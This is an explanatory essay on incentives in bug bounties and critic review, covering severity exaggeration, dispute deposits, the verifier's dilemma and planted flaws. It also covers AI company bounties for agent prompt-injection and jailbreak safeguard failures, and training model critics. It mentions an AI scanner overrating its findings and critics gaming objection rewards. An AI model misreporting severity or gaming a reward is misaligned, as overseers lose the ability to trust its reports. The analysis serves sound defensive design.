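Most bounties pay more for more serious flaws, which directs effort toward those flaws but also rewards exaggeration. Curl paid roughly $500 for a low-severity flaw and almost $5,000 for a high-severity one. Suppose a researcher finds a low-severity flaw and there is a 10% chance that the team will accept a "high" rating. Claiming "high" would earn an average of 0.1 × $5,000 + 0.9 × $500 = $950, compared with $500 for an honest rating. A deposit lost for exaggeration would have to exceed $500 to remove the advantage, but Cantina's examples use deposits of only $10 and $100.

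Stenberg says that researchers normally rate a flaw several degrees higher than the team does, and that understating one is "basically unheard of". Removing the money does not stop the overrating, since Anthropic's scanner also overrated its findings. A second reviewer could rate the flaw without seeing the researcher's rating, so that their rating cannot influence the payment.

### What stricter rules cost the organisation

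These rules add work for honest researchers but not for attackers, who never submit reports. Oyama and colleagues model this as a race between researchers and attackers to find the same severe flaws. In their main example, stricter rules cut the number of expert researchers from about 26 to 9. The company spends less on reviewing reports and paying bounties, but attackers find more of the flaws first.

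The rules therefore benefit a company only if reviewing reports is expensive enough. In the model's units, the break-even review burden is 0.21 when a breach costs 30 and 0.85 when it costs 100, so the companies with the most to lose from a breach are the least likely to benefit. The harm is also easy to miss, because the researchers who remain face fewer rivals and succeed more often, so a platform that tracks success per researcher will see an improvement.

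The model leaves out spam, which the rules are meant to stop, so it cannot show that they are harmful overall. But it does provide a practical test: a rule has helped if the savings exceed the cost of a breach multiplied by the number of valid severe reports lost. If a rule saves $60,000 a year and loses one such report, it has helped a company for which a breach would cost $50,000, but the test is inconclusive if a breach would cost $500,000.

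### Claims that stand unless someone disputes them

Some blockchain systems accept a claim automatically unless somebody puts money behind a dispute. A review could work the same way:

1. The author claims that the bank program is correct and deposits $1,000.
2. For one week, anyone can dispute the claim by depositing $1,000.
3. If nobody does, the claim stands and the author gets the deposit back.
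4. If somebody does, a judge rules. The winner recovers its deposit and receives $500 of the loser's. The other $500 pays for the judge.

A critic who stands to win $500 or lose a $1,000 deposit gains on average only if the chance of winning is above two thirds. A sound objection that succeeds 80% of the time gains the critic $200 on average, while a bluff that succeeds 10% of the time loses $850. If the winner received the loser's whole deposit, an author could dispute their own false claim from a second account, argue badly and lose to themselves at no cost. This would protect the claim from real critics if each claim can be disputed only once. Because the winner receives only half the deposit, the trick costs the author $500.

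A claim is confirmed if nobody challenges it, but the lack of a challenge is weak evidence that the claim is true. Several critics may have checked the program and found nothing. It is also possible that nobody looked, or that the only person who noticed the missing lock did not have $1,000 for the deposit.

Deposits can also let a richer side intimidate a poorer one. Suppose either side may double the stakes, a side that cannot match the increase loses, and the winner collects half of the loser's stake. The author has $3,000, a correct program and a 90% chance of winning before the judge. A rich challenger raises the stakes to $2,000, which the author matches, and then doubles them to $4,000, which is more than the author has. Matching would have had an expected value of 0.9 × $2,000 − 0.1 × $4,000 = $1,400 for the author. Instead, the author forfeits $2,000, and the challenger collects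 $1,000 without making any argument about the program.

The same bluff would lose the challenger $3,400 on average against an author who could match, so it is profitable if more than about 77% of authors have to give up. Fixed deposits prevent this escalation, and so does a rule that the judge hears the case even if one side cannot match. Neither stops a competitor who is willing to lose $850 to gain $5,000 from delaying the program.

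### Why critics stop looking

Deposits create another problem when they work well, known as the verifier's dilemma. Checking the bank program might take $50 worth of a critic's time, find an existing flaw 80% of the time, and earn $500 when it does. Ignoring lost disputes, checking pays only if more than 50/(0.8 × 500), or 12.5%, of programs are flawed. If careful authors bring the rate down to 1%, each check earns $4 on average and costs $50. Critics then stop checking, which gives authors less reason to be careful.

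The operator could make checking break even by raising the reward to $6,250. But with a $1,000 deposit, disputing would then be profitable at a 14% chance of success instead of 67%, so many more bluffs would be worthwhile.

Cheaper checking helps without this side effect. If an AI model can check a program for $1, checking is worth the money even when only one program in 400 is flawed. Cheap checking probably explains much of the flood of good reports that curl received after its rewards ended, and the maintainers' time is now the scarce resource.

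### Planted flaws

The other remedy is for the operator to plant flaws and pay critics for finding them. Truebit, a system for checking large computations for a blockchain, proposed such "forced errors" for this reason.

Let *r* be the share of programs with real flaws, *m* the share with planted ones, *d* the chance that a check finds a flaw, *w* the reward and *c* the cost of checking. A critic that cannot tell which programs contain a planted flaw will find it worthwhile to check when

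*d* × *w* × [*m* + (1 − *m*)*r*] > *c*

Solving for *m* gives

*m* > (*c*/(*dw*) − *r*) / (1 − *r*)

With the numbers above, this is (0.125 − 0.01)/0.99, or about 11.6%, so the operator should plant a flaw in roughly twelve of every hundred programs. It will pay about $50 per program in rewards, almost all for planted flaws, so in effect it is paying for the critic's time. This is worthwhile if an undetected real flaw would cost more than about $6,250.

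The operator can plant fewer flaws if the prize for finding one is larger. With $5,000 for a planted flaw and $500 for a real one, planting flaws in just over 1% of programs is enough, at about the same total cost. The larger prize doesn't encourage bluffing, because the operator awards it only for flaws it has a record of planting. As with random audits, the critic must not know which programs are used for the check. The operator also has to remove every planted flaw before release.

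### How AI companies define a valid finding

AI companies run bounties for failures of their models' safeguards as well as for ordinary security flaws. Safeguard failures are harder to define, because a model may behave differently each time. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, announced in March (OpenAI, 2026), covers cases where an attacker's text takes over a user's AI agent, but the behaviour must be reproducible at least 50% of the time. Reports of other harmful actions by an agent must show plausible and material harm.

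A threshold like this needs enough trials to be fair. If a reviewer tries to reproduce a failure ten times and requires five successes, a failure that occurs 60% of the time will qualify in 83% of reviews. One that occurs 40% of the time, which could still be dangerous, will qualify in 37%. The missing lock, which loses money once in ten million transfers, would never qualify unless the critic could control the order of the steps.

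For biological risks, the company can fix the test in advance. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person who found a single prompt that made the model answer all five preset questions despite its safeguards. In July, OpenAI made the program permanent and private, and raised the prize to $50,000. A preset test leaves little to argue about, but it excludes any failure the company did not anticipate. Anthropic pays up to $35,000, depending on how detailed and accurate the harmful answers are under an internal rubric. For ordinary security flaws, Anthropic pays nothing if the report lacks the detail needed to reproduce the problem.

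Companies mostly settle disputes themselves. OpenAI awards partial prizes at its discretion, and Anthropic reserves the right to decide what counts as substantial harmful information. Because the company also pays the rewards, it saves money by rejecting a valid report. Cantina offers more protection, with a "disputed" status and a mediation process for researchers who disagree with a client's decision.

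### Which devices suit a model critic in training

A model critic cannot escape a penalty by opening a new account, because the operator controls every copy. The requirement to prove a reported flaw applies most directly to model critics, and *RLAC* already trains its critic this way. The operator should also limit the permitted starting conditions, or training will favour failures that could never occur in use.

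A small fee for every objection, whatever the ruling, would discourage long lists of minor complaints. If an upheld objection earns 1 and an overruled one earns 0 before the fee, a fee of 0.1 makes objecting worthwhile only when the chance of success is above 10%. The critic can also stake points on its objection as a deposit. The stakes should be fixed and the balances reset for each case, so that no critic can accumulate enough points to force an author to concede. Reputation is less useful because each training update changes the critic. After training, a limit on the number of objections could still protect the judge's time.

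Planted flaws suit training particularly well. An operator can delete the lock from the correct bank program to get two versions that differ only in the flaw. If a true objection earns 1 point and a false one loses 1, a critic that alleges the timing bug in both versions scores 0, the same as a critic that never objects. A critic that checks for the lock and objects only when it is missing scores 1. Because the operator knows which version has the flaw, no judge has to rule on the objections.

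The planted flaws need to vary, however. If the operator always creates them by deleting a line, the critic may learn to spot deletions and miss design errors. Real bugs from a project's history would work better, provided the critic has not seen the fixes in its training data.
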